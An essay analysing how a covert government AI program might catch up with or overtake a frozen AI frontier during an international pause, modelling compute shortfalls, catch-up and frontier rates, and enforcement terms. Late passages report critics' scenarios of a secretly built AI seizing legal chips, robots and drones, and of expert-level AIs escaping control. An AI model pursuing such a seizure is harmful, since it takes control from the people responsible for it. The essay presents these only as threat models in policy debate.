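The strongest evidence that a developer can pass the frontier with less compute comes from OpenAI. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The same run would take about 1 to 4.5 years on 10,000 H100s.

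The saving came from post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get much more from reinforcement learning on reasoning, and tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pre-training budget. To use Epoch AI's round numbers, suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a model with $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training budget would perform equally well for about a ninth of the total cost. OpenAI could then increase post-training on the smaller model until it outperformed the larger one.

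A smaller final run can produce a more capable model, so an enforcer who looks only for runs larger than the last legal one could miss the run that surpasses it. But although GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5 was probably higher. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Post-training takes a lot of testing, and people have to design the tasks and data for it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 because experiments on so large a model would have taken more time or compute than OpenAI had.

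The smaller run may also have benefited from the larger one. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the larger model's. Epoch AI sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much GPT-5 gained this way. A covert program with access to the frozen model could also train on a strong model's outputs, so it might have this part of OpenAI's advantage too.

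Whether a covert program could do the same depends mostly on when the pause begins. GPT-5's gains came from a new and barely used way to spend compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months, and further increases would then be as expensive as any others. A covert program would have had an easy way to surpass the last legal model if a pause had begun in late 2024, but if the pause begins after developers have used up those gains, the program will have to find the next such opening itself. It would also have an easy way to surpass any large model that its developer had pre-trained but not had time to post-train well before the pause.

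### AI researchers in place of chips

A program short of chips and people might use AI to do the research. If AI systems improve AI software, and better software makes the systems better at research, progress could speed up even without new hardware, in what is called a software intelligence explosion.

Forethought's paper, by Davidson and Houlden, models the case in which AI can fully automate AI research. By its definition, the developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The amount of compute stays fixed, as it would for a program that can't get more chips. Leaving out constants, the level of software S changes as follows:

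dS/dt = (L^α × X^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and it grows in proportion to S. X is experiment compute, which stays the same. The exponent α is the weight of thinking relative to experiments, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β allows for improvements becoming harder to find. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the previous one, so progress speeds up if r = λα/β, which counts only the return to thinking, is greater than 1. Forethought's central values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. With these values, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before, until software approaches its limits.

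In the model, software progress also speeds up immediately when automation arrives, by a factor of 8 in the central case. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Three years of progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about 45 points on the Capabilities Index.

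The value of r is largely a judgement. Forethought starts from 1.4, an estimate for image recognition. It doubles that because better training also makes each system more capable, then raises it to about 4 to account for post-training. It then lowers the estimate to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen as software improves. Its full range is 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could speed up or fade out.

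Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) reach an even faster central estimate by a different method in *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement to AI 2027. They also assume no growth in training compute. Their median estimate is that superintelligence arrives about a year after a superhuman coder, a system that does all the coding in AI research better than the best engineers. The upper end of their 80% interval is beyond 2100, and they say the forecast relies heavily on intuition. They suppose that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, but they expect overall progress to become only five times as fast, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results.

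The main dispute is over how far thinking can replace experiments. In Forethought's equation, more thinking can make up for less compute without limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, tries to measure how easily laboratories can substitute researchers for compute. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a program could make up for missing chips with AI researchers. In its alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, they are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution near zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. The data on research compute and wages are too thin to decide between the two models. Tadepalli leaves the question open, since his model covers only how AI replaces human thinking, not when a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence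 explosion.

Training compute could be a limit too. Epoch AI's essay on software progress points out that existing models of an intelligence explosion leave out how much past progress came from using a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger training runs. Automated researchers could escape this limit by finding methods that work much better at the same scale, or by building better data and training environments. The essay says this is probably hard, but gives something like a 15% chance to the extreme case of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a year.

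The most direct evidence from 2026 suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, multiplies together the return to research (about 1), the gain in research productivity from one more point on the Capabilities Index, and the 6.5 points gained for each e-fold rise in efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so a one-point gain in capability has to raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Engineers' reports suggest that the actual increase has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, which makes the product roughly 0.6.

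That is not far below the threshold, and the paper finds that the figure has been rising. It cites productivity gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold in a METR survey of technical workers, and of about fourfold in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Both estimates are weak evidence because they are self-reported. If progress is tenfold a year, the implied return to research is 2 instead of 1, which would already put the product above 1. But AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If training cost is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them, unlimited progress on that one would at most halve the total cost. The paper predicts that such limits will produce temporary spurts of progress.

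A covert program has to run both its AI researchers and their experiments on the same chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a superhuman coder requires that a company could run 30 agents per human researcher on 5% of its compute. A program with a thirtieth of that compute could run only one agent for each of the company's researchers on 5% of its own. In Forethought's simple equation for the initial jump, 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast speed up progress about 15-fold. With the faster thinking but no extra researchers, the gain is 5.5-fold. But having a thirtieth of the compute for experiments slows progress by the same factor, so the program would progress at about the pace the leading company reached with human researchers before the pause. It would be slower if experiments matter more than the equation assumes.

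Such a system would still help the program by removing the need to recruit a leading laboratory's staff in secret. But the program would have one only if the frozen model could already do the work, or if the program had first surpassed that model in some other way.

### A learning method that needs little compute

All these estimates assume that AI will keep developing much as it has, which some people doubt. In the discussion of Plan A on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant argues that if researchers can go on sharing ideas, they will probably discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. He says Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to learn as brains do, holds the same view. He adds that large amounts of compute are almost useless for this kind of theoretical work. If so, limits on chips would not prevent the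 discovery or reveal who was close to making it.

The human brain is the best argument that such a method is possible. Forethought cites an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP. That is 290 H100e running for 100 days, fewer chips than some buyers of smuggled hardware acquired in a single order. Forethought's toy assumption is that training a system able to automate AI research would take 10^28 FLOP, which would make the brain about 10,000 times as efficient. It also sees room to improve on the brain, since people can't copy knowledge directly to one another and have only a few decades to learn. These estimates are loose, and the 10^24 FLOP leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before a person started learning.

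The Plan A authors reply that such jumps have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests the problem is hard. They would worry more if there were a reason for much more effort to go into the search during a pause, and they allow that advances in neuroscience might make it easier. Another participant in the discussion under the announcement estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make a breakthrough on small hardware unlikely, but he calls the question an important crux.

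No advance since 2017 has let a small cluster pass the frontier, and the Transformer, the largest of them, showed most of its value only in large runs. This is some evidence that a breakthrough is unlikely to let a small cluster do so during a pause, but several years without one are weak evidence about a pause that lasts for decades. If the chance of such a discovery were 1% a year, the chance of at least one would be 13% over the 14 years to 2040 and 26% over 30 years.

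Anyone who learned of such a breakthrough could use it, so it would not favour covert programs in particular. Governments would still be in the best position, because they have more chips and knowledge than most. One participant in the discussion describes a case where American and Chinese officials monitor each other's laboratories, so both learn of the method. Each government could then use it in secret, and neither could be sure that the other had not.

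## Judging whether a frozen frontier makes the covert task easier

A simple model can compare a covert program's progress with and without a pause, using the program's compute shortfall, the catch-up rate and the frontier rate. The model's figures are illustrative because both rates are still disputed.

### An illustrative model

Suppose a covert program starts with the leaders' methods and a fixed stock of chips, which can supply a tenth of the last legal model's training compute in a run of the same length. Until the program matches that model, the compute it needs to do so falls each year by the catch-up rate, a. After that, its methods improve each year by the frontier rate, b.

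If the frozen model's training compute is 1, reproducing the model takes 1/a^t after t years. The program catches up when this has fallen to a tenth:

t = ln 10 / ln a

Closing a tenfold gap takes 2.1 years at a catch-up rate of 3, 1.3 years at 6 and 0.8 years at 20. Building a tenfold lead then takes another ln 10 / ln b years, where b is the frontier rate. That is 2.1 years at a rate of 3 and 5.7 years at 1.5. The leaders achieved a rate of about 3 while their research effort was growing fast, and 1.5 is a guess at what a small, isolated program could manage. A tenfold lead is about 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

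Across both stages, the program takes 2.9 years to reach its tenfold lead in the fastest case and 7.8 years in the slowest. Most of that difference comes from the frontier rate, b. Raising b from 1.5 to 3 saves 3.6 years, while raising a from 3 to 20 saves 1.3.

These totals assume that everything that helped the program catch up keeps helping after it has caught up. If none of the extra speed from copying carried over, a hundredfold improvement at the frontier rate alone would take 4.2 years at threefold improvement per year and 11.4 years at 1.5-fold.

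### The same program without a pause

Now suppose there is no pause, and the training compute of the best legal model grows fivefold a year. The covert program keeps the same fixed stock of chips, so that the freeze is the only difference between the two cases. This is unrealistic, since without a pause a government could buy chips and train models openly, so the comparison understates how much a pause would set such a government back.

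A legal model from year s takes 5^s times as much compute to train as the model from year 0. By year T, other developers have had T − s years to find cheaper ways to reproduce it, so the compute required has fallen to 5^s / a^(T − s). The program can match the newest legal model for which this is no more than a tenth:

5^s / a^(T − s) = 1/10

Taking logarithms and solving for s gives:

s = (T × ln a − ln 10) / (ln 5 + ln a)

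With a catch-up rate of 6, after three years:

s = (5.38 − 2.30) / 3.40 ≈ 0.9

We can check this by comparing compute requirements. The legal model of year 0.9 takes about 4.3 times as much compute as the model of year 0. By year 3, sixfold annual progress has reduced that requirement by a factor of about 43, to a tenth of what the year 0 model took. So the program has matched the legal frontier of year 0.9 and trails the current one by 2.1 years. The gap grows by almost six months each year. Under a pause, the same program would have been level with the legal frontier since year 1.3.

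The formula also gives a plausible starting point. At T = 0, it puts the program about eight months behind the leaders, and the best open-weight models have trailed the leaders by four to eight months.

Setting s to 0 gives the date when the program reaches the capability of the year-0 model, which is the model a pause would have frozen. That gives T = ln 10 / ln a, the same as under a pause. The fivefold growth doesn't affect this date because later legal models don't make an earlier one easier or harder to reproduce. If the catch-up rate is unchanged, freezing the frontier removes the lead that legal developers would otherwise have had by the date the program reaches today's capability, but it does not bring that date forward. If the freeze also slows the catch-up rate, the date moves later. A fall from 6 to 3 would delay it by about ten months.

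After year 1.3, the freeze makes the program less capable than it would otherwise have been, because without a pause it could keep copying newer models, which is faster than finding new methods. The table shows effective compute relative to the model of year 0, with a catch-up rate of 6. In the no-pause columns, legal developers improve their methods threefold a year.

| Year | Legal frontier, no pause | Covert program, no pause | Covert program, pause, b = 3 | Covert program, pause, b = 1.5 |
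|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 225 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 12 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | about 760,000 | 200 | 59 | 4.5 |

In this model, the program progresses more slowly beyond the year-0 level under a pause whenever the catch-up rate is higher than the frontier rate. If the two rates are equal, the pause doesn't change what the program can build. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the work on Plan A, applies similar reasoning to China. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He believes Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

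The last row extrapolates beyond the evidence. If a program with a fixed stock of chips tried to copy models trained with thousands of times as much compute, it would presumably run into other limits, such as the compute needed to run models that large.

### Parity, leadership and danger

In the illustration, the program matches the year-0 model after 1.3 years with or without a pause, unless it has the frozen weights. Under a pause, that model would still be the legal frontier, whereas without one the legal frontier would already have 32 times as much effective compute.

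The covert program can take the lead only under the pause. After catching up, it needs another 0.7 years at a frontier rate of 3, or 1.9 years at 1.5, to get five points ahead on the Capabilities Index. It therefore gains a clear lead between year 2.0 and year 3.2.

A covert program would probably be ahead of a larger group of developers than existed when the pause began. One participant in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement supposes that a pause forbids anything more capable than Claude Mythos. He expects China to build up to that level anyway, so that if the deal collapsed, dozens of laboratories might be close to superintelligence instead of one or two. Kokotajlo wants others to catch up. He told 80,000 Hours that this would happen naturally once companies published their research and stopped short of an intelligence explosion, and that it would prevent a few executives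 or one president from controlling the most capable systems. A covert program would then have no single strong rival, but many developers could respond quickly if they found out about it.

The next table uses the same rates as before and gives the year each party reaches D, the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous.

| D as a multiple of the last legal model | Legal developers, no pause | Covert program, no pause | Covert program, pause, b = 3 | Covert program, pause, b = 1.5 |
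|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 18.3 |

If D is ten times the frozen level, legal developers would reach it in less than a year without a pause. With a pause, nobody reaches it for at least 3.4 years, but the first to do so is a secret program that no regulator can inspect, run by a government that may have trained the model in a hurry. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on how much safer the legal developers would have been. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably be catastrophic whoever built it should value the extra years highly, while someone who trusts the leading companies to handle it and mainly fears a hostile government has less reason to want the freeze.

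The table leaves out AI's contribution to AI research. Including it would make most of the dates earlier, especially for legal developers if there were no pause, because they would have the best models and the most chips to run them on.

A freeze also holds back the people who would have to defend against the covert program. Without a pause, the legal frontier in year three would be about 37 points above the program on the Capabilities Index. Under a pause, the program would be 4.5 to 12 points above the best model that any company, hospital or army could legally use.

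How much a covert program's lead matters depends on the threat. In computer security, a more capable model may find flaws that the defenders' models miss, so the lead itself is dangerous. But the defenders have many more chips, and because the frozen model doesn't change, they can spend years using it to find and repair every flaw it can detect. These advantages would help most against a covert program that was only slightly ahead.

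The defenders' level may matter less in biology. Kokotajlo thinks that society can mostly manage misuse by weak actors, except for biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence. If so, a better legal model would not fully protect against a covert one, and D matters more than who leads. It is less clear whether persuasion also favours the attacker. A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion points out that if people rely on AI assistants to protect them from manipulation, a stronger AI can try to manipulate the assistants, and asks whether anyone knows that defence has the advantage there.

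### Plan A's forecasts for a covert project

Under Plan A, unlike a strict freeze, the legal ceiling keeps rising until the mid-2030s. All parties then pause at what the plan calls top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is roughly as capable as the best human experts but cheaper and faster. Until that pause, a covert project has to catch up with a frontier that is still advancing. 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's view that a project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent projects.

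The AI Futures Project expects such an effort to be slow. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports its calculation that if China hid 1.5% of its compute and used it to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage. Alexander contributed some of the writing to Plan A, so his account is not an independent check.

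One of the plan's authors puts the chance that a covert project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%. His estimate is low because he thinks the project would struggle to stay hidden, monitoring would make it very hard to use the legal expert-level AIs for secret research, and the project would face the thirtyfold shortfall in compute. He puts the chance that the deal itself will have collapsed or badly decayed by then at about 50%.

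The 10% combines the chance of making enough progress by 2040 with the chance of escaping detection. A project with a 20% chance of making enough progress in time and a 50% chance of staying hidden would have a 10% chance overall. So would one with a 50% chance of making enough progress and a 20% chance of staying hidden, but an enforcer who has little faith in detection should find that project much more worrying.

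A participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion was baffled by how slowly the covert Chinese project progresses in one branch of the scenario. He reads that branch as implying TED-AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. The deal takes full effect in early 2030, and in the branch where everyone races, superintelligence arrives in 2031. So he asks why the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work, especially when the plan requires legal developers to publish their research.

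One of the authors replies that compute drives progress, and that the covert project has far too little of it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* cites a rule from the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that rule, a project with a thirtieth of the leaders' compute would take about 11 years to do what they do in one. That is close to the published forecast.

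The AI Futures Project's rule is steeper than other estimates of how much research slows when compute is short. The AI 2027 team's interviewees expected a tenfold cut in compute to slow research by 40%. At the same rate, a thirtyfold cut would make a year's work take about two years. Under Forethought's square-root equation, it would take 5.5 years. A steeper rule makes sense for an intelligence explosion, in which a project with fewer chips has fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. But the forecast of a decade depends heavily on that rule.

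The illustrative model gives shorter times too. At a catch-up rate of 6, a thirtyfold shortfall takes 1.9 years to close. If TED-AI is a year of ordinary legal progress beyond the frozen level, D is 15 times E, and reaching it takes another 2.5 years at a frontier rate of 3. The total is 4.4 years, against about 13 in the covert branch. Progress in methods would have to be a third as fast as in the illustration for the total to reach 13 years. If AI assistance would have let the leaders make three years of ordinary progress in their last year, D is about 3,400 times E and the total rises to 9.3 years. A much smaller slowdown would then bring it to 13.

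Plan A tries to slow progress in methods. It aims for most of the improvement in legal models to come from extra compute, because a covert project can learn a published method but can't download chips. It also predicts that companies will invest less in methods that they must publish. Some participants in the AI Futures Project's discussion are sceptical. One points out that being first still has advantages, and another reports that a Plan A author has since agreed, in a podcast, that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

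A critic in the same discussion doubts that regulators could manage it. He imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset that turns out to make its model smarter. The American agency responsible has 200 staff, many of them busy with other complaints about AI, and by the time it contacts the Indian regulator, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique. He thinks such regulation could at most halve the pace of progress. In the illustration, halving the pace would lengthen 4.4 years to 8.7, and the covert project would reach TED-AI in late 2038.

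The plan says its authors had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it and are still substantially uncertain. They would worry much more about covert projects if the deal began when an intelligence explosion was already well under way, instead of a year before AI can automate coding, as in the scenario. Their confidence that no covert project exists in 2040 also depends partly on better detection methods, including reliable lie detectors, which Kokotajlo gives about a two-thirds chance of existing in such a world. One author thinks the authorities would very likely detect a project of 500,000 H100e even without lie detectors, but he is less sure of this than he would be with them.

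Under Plan A, a covert project that reached TED-AI in 2043 would only match what legal developers had been using since the mid-2030s. It would become a serious threat once it surpassed that level. By then its opponents would have enormous numbers of expert-level AIs, whereas they would have today's models under a strict freeze at today's level. One critic of the plan sees those legal AIs as the greater danger. He argues that no regulation could keep millions of systems as clever as the best human scientists under control, so someone would lose control of them long before a covert project mattered.

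Alexander also describes a limit on any pause, however well its enforcers find hidden chips. He warns in Astral Codex Ten that as methods and chips improve, a dangerous model may eventually need only the kind of hardware a university owns, and then no government could trust another's compliance. He suggests that a deal could therefore last a few decades at most. Forethought's toy figure for a system that can automate AI research is 10^28 FLOP, which today would take about 2.9 million H100e running for 100 days. Better methods alone would reduce that to 100 H100e in about 25 years if efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, but in only nine years if it grew threefold. A few decades is therefore a reasonable estimate only if the pause slows research a great deal.

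### 100,000 hidden chips under a shutdown or under Plan A

Some critics of Plan A would prefer to shut down AI development altogether. One participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposes that governments also destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories depend on. He and Kokotajlo disagree about whether this would make a covert project with 100,000 chips more or less dangerous.

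Kokotajlo thinks such a project would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a great deal under a shutdown. He imagines the world in 2040, when people have learned to live without computers and talks about restarting AI have stalled. Since 2030, the covert project has made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient. It is a few years from fully automating AI research and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. This efficiency gain works out to between 1.3-fold and 1.6-fold a year, a range that includes the illustration's lower frontier rate of 1.5.

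The two plans leave the project with very different shares of the world's compute. In Plan A, 100,000 H100e would be 0.05% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2029, and much less as legal construction continued. After a shutdown that destroyed most chips, the same chips could be the largest cluster in the world.

His critic is less worried, because he thinks governments frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories would not want to run a covert project, and he doubts that anyone else could hide 100,000 chips. Another participant objects that each government could still gain an advantage by going a little beyond the agreed limit, so fear would only lead them to agree on a lower one. The critic answers that countries sometimes keep their promises even when cheating would benefit them. He also thinks there is a more than 70% chance that spies would discover the project, and that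 other countries would then very probably bomb it.

The critic's point about hardware is easier to quantify. He believes that chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and with the factories gone, the project couldn't replace them. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, a third would be left after five years and about a tenth after ten. The ten-year loss would cancel a tenfold gain in efficiency and reduce a hundredfold gain to tenfold. Kokotajlo's scenario would then require results at the top of his range, or a program that ran its chips gently or kept many in reserve. The five-year figure is the critic's understanding, not a measurement, and he is unsure whether the plan allows for it.

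The critic also argues that an advanced AI would be less useful to a covert program after a shutdown. Unless it could take over the world from a basement, it would have to build factories, robots and weapons, which other countries would notice in a world without modern computing. Under Plan A, the factories, robots and chips would already exist, so a secretly built AI could find a way to seize a few per cent of the legal chips and then use the robot economy and its drones.

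Forethought's figures support that last argument. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A government that seized 1% of the chips in 2040 would have 100 times as much compute as the whole world had in 2030. By the AI Futures Project's rule, an intelligence explosion using all the available compute would be about 25 times as fast in 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast in 2040, so one that would have taken a year in 2030 could take less than a day in 2040.

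None of this makes the hidden chips any faster. The danger comes from a government that develops its methods in secret and then openly breaks the deal using legal chips. Plan A's defence is that rival governments could destroy one another's new data centres, but Forethought doubts they would be willing to, since most of their own economies would be destroyed too. Forethought prefers to begin by limiting hardware and letting legal models improve through better methods, though it concedes that methods leak to covert projects much more easily than chips do.

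The disagreement is partly about what a dangerous AI would have to do. If it could cause a catastrophe using only a laboratory or a network connection, a shutdown would leave everyone else with weak defences, and Kokotajlo's concern is stronger. If it needed an industrial base, Plan A would already have built one that it could use. For the first decade or so, the shutdown looks safer against a covert project with 100,000 chips that nobody can replace. That would change if the project could make its own chips. Kokotajlo doesn't think the answer is obvious, and says a shutdown might be better than Plan A.

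### The inputs that matter most

The table shows results from the illustrative model with one or two assumptions changed at a time. It gives the years from the start of the pause until the program matches the frozen model, and until the program has ten times that model's effective compute.

| Change | Matches the frozen model | Tenfold ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None (tenfold shortfall, a = 6, b = 3) | 1.3 | 3.4 |
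| Program has the frozen weights | 0 | 3.3 |
| No shortfall in compute | 0 | 2.1 |
| Thirtyfold shortfall | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Catch-up rate of 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Catch-up rate of 20 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Frontier rate of 1.5 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| A fifth of chips fail each year | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Frontier rate of 1.5, and a fifth of chips fail each year | 1.5 | 14.1 |

The date of parity depends most on whether the program can get the weights. Without them, parity comes within about two years for every plausible value in the table. Stealing the weights makes a tenfold lead arrive only about a month sooner.

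A large lead depends mainly on the frontier rate and on whether the program can replace its chips. Chip losses matter more when methods improve slowly. If methods improve threefold a year, a program that loses a fifth of its chips each year still increases its effective compute 2.4-fold annually. If methods improve by only half, the same losses reduce annual growth in effective compute from 50% to 20%.

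The date of danger also depends on how far D is above the frozen level, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Each factor of ten delays the date by 2.1 years at a frontier rate of 3 and by 5.7 years at 1.5. The distance depends largely on when the pause starts. If governments wait another year to start it, legal developers bring the frontier 15 times closer to D. The covert program's shortfall also grows, by a factor of about 2.2 if its hidden stock grows 2.25-fold a year along with the world's compute, but this delays the program by only about five months. The net effect of waiting a year is to shorten the time between the start of the pause and the date of danger by two years at a frontier rate of 3, and by more than six at 1.5.

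## Choosing the terms of a pause with both targets in mind

Whoever drafts a pause has to decide how long it lasts, what it limits, which research stays legal and what happens to existing chips and models. Some of these terms mainly slow a covert program's attempt to match the frozen model, while others mainly slow its attempt to surpass it. For each term, the table compares a plain capability freeze with and without that term.

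| Term | Catching up | Surpassing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the pause within two years | Harder if the shortfall is large | A large lead becomes unlikely | Little time for safety research |
| Lower a compute limit as methods improve | Little change | Little change | Inspectors must monitor ever smaller computers |
| Raise the legal ceiling jointly | Harder | Harder | Everyone moves closer to dangerous capability |
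| Ban some AI research | Slightly harder | Much harder | Governments must police scientists |
| Publish all AI research | Easier | Easier | Companies lose trade secrets |
| Secure the frozen weights | Much harder | Slightly harder | Security must be in place before the pause |
| Monitor the use of legal models | Slightly harder | Little change | Less privacy for ordinary users |
| Stop making chips and destroy old ones | Little change | Harder in a long pause | The economy loses computing power |
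| Let trailing states build up to the frozen level | Legal, so easy | Slightly easier, with less reason to try | Leaders give up their lead |

### A short pause and a long one

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a short pause. Governments would gain the ability to cut the world's available compute by about 90% to 99% for one to two years, and would use it at a critical moment, for example if near-superintelligent AI began to act dangerously. He argues that a year of emergency effort can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. In one version, every new industrial AI chip would contain a lock that disabled it unless three international bodies signed a permission each week. The signatures would cover all chips or none, so a government couldn't exempt its own military.

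The compute needed to reproduce the frozen model falls 3-fold in one year and 9-fold in two at the lowest of the three catch-up rates, 6-fold and 36-fold at the middle rate, and 20-fold and 400-fold at the highest. A covert program catches up before the pause ends only if its compute shortfall is smaller than this reduction. A program with a thirtyfold shortfall would not catch up within one year at any of these rates, but would within two years at the middle and highest rates. With a tenfold shortfall, it would narrowly fail to catch up within two years at the lowest rate.

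A program that caught up during a two-year pause would have little time to go further. If it started with a tenth of the compute the frozen model took, and its methods improved threefold a year once past the frontier, it would end the pause about 5 points ahead on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index at the middle catch-up rate and 9 points ahead at the highest. A program that started with as much compute as the frozen model took could end 14 points ahead. For a short pause, it therefore makes sense to focus on delaying parity, above all by keeping the program from getting the frozen model's weights.

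Buterin's lock has an advantage over a legal order to switch off data centres, because it would also stop any hidden chip that contained it. If governments cut lawful compute by 99% while a covert program went on using 0.75% of the world's chips (Plan A's median estimate), the program would have three-quarters as much compute as all lawful users together. After a 90% cut, it would have about a thirteenth as much.

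But chips made before the lock existed would keep running. If the world's compute grows 2.25-fold a year and old chips stay in service, locked chips would provide 90% of it after about three years of production and 99% after nearly six. Before production could begin, developing a lock that a competent state couldn't break would take two to five years, according to an estimate cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty. A government that wanted this option by 2030 would need to have started already.

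Buterin himself calls the idea a stopgap, since a laptop can probably do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. The compute needed for a training run the size of Grok 4's would have to fall about 11-fold a year to shrink from 145,000 H100e to one in five years, which is close to Epoch AI's guess of tenfold. At threefold a year, it would take almost 11 years. Either way, a pause lasting decades would outlast any shortfall a covert program is likely to have. Drafters of a long pause should expect the program to reach parity and should put most of their effort into slowing its discovery of new methods and its supply of chips.

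A long pause might eventually have to cover consumer hardware too. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that Plan A would respond if production of consumer chips looked set to double. The suggested responses are tradable production quotas, a redesign that makes the chips useless for training AI, or both. At current growth rates, production would double by the mid-2030s.

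### Fixed, falling and rising ceilings

MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so their draft agreement limits training compute instead. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to a model that predates the agreement. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

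The top limit is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. MIRI chose it because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, models of that size seemed safe with 2025 methods, and a low limit leaves room for methods to improve. The separate limit for older models is a response to open weights. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they can try to prevent large modifications. The lowest limit is about what 16 H100s can do in a week, and 16 H100e is also the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored.

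If these limits never changed, better methods would gradually make them useless. The table shows how long it would be before someone could reproduce a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model within each limit.

| Limit | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (prohibited above this) | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 9.8 years | 6.0 years | 3.6 years |

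After the dates in the first row, legal developers could surpass the frozen model without breaking the limit, unless inspectors rejected their methods. After the dates in the second row, anyone with 16 H100s could reproduce the frozen model in a week without telling an inspector, and a covert program would hardly need to hide. The capability that a fixed compute limit allows therefore rises over time, at a rate nobody chooses.

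The remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals, describes an international body that would set a moratorium threshold and update it to account for new techniques. To hold capability steady while methods improve threefold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 within five years. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100e to a fifteenth of an H100e, less than a high-end gaming card offers today. MIRI considers monitoring of that kind morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is its main reason for also restricting research.

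Lowering the limit doesn't directly slow a covert program, which ignores the limit anyway. It does stop legal developers from producing stronger models for the program to copy. But a low limit also makes those developers less able to respond. A covert program running 10,000 H100e for 100 days could use 35 times as much compute as any new model could lawfully use.

It also matters which compute the limit counts. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes a disagreement over whether a threshold should count only pre-training or also post-training and use. A limit on pre-training alone would have let OpenAI make much of the progress between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. MIRI's draft counts all training, including reinforcement learning, but not the compute used to run a finished model. Small jobs would still escape notice. For example, DeepSeek's distillation of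 R1 into a model with 14 billion parameters took about a thirtieth of the FLOP that would require approval.

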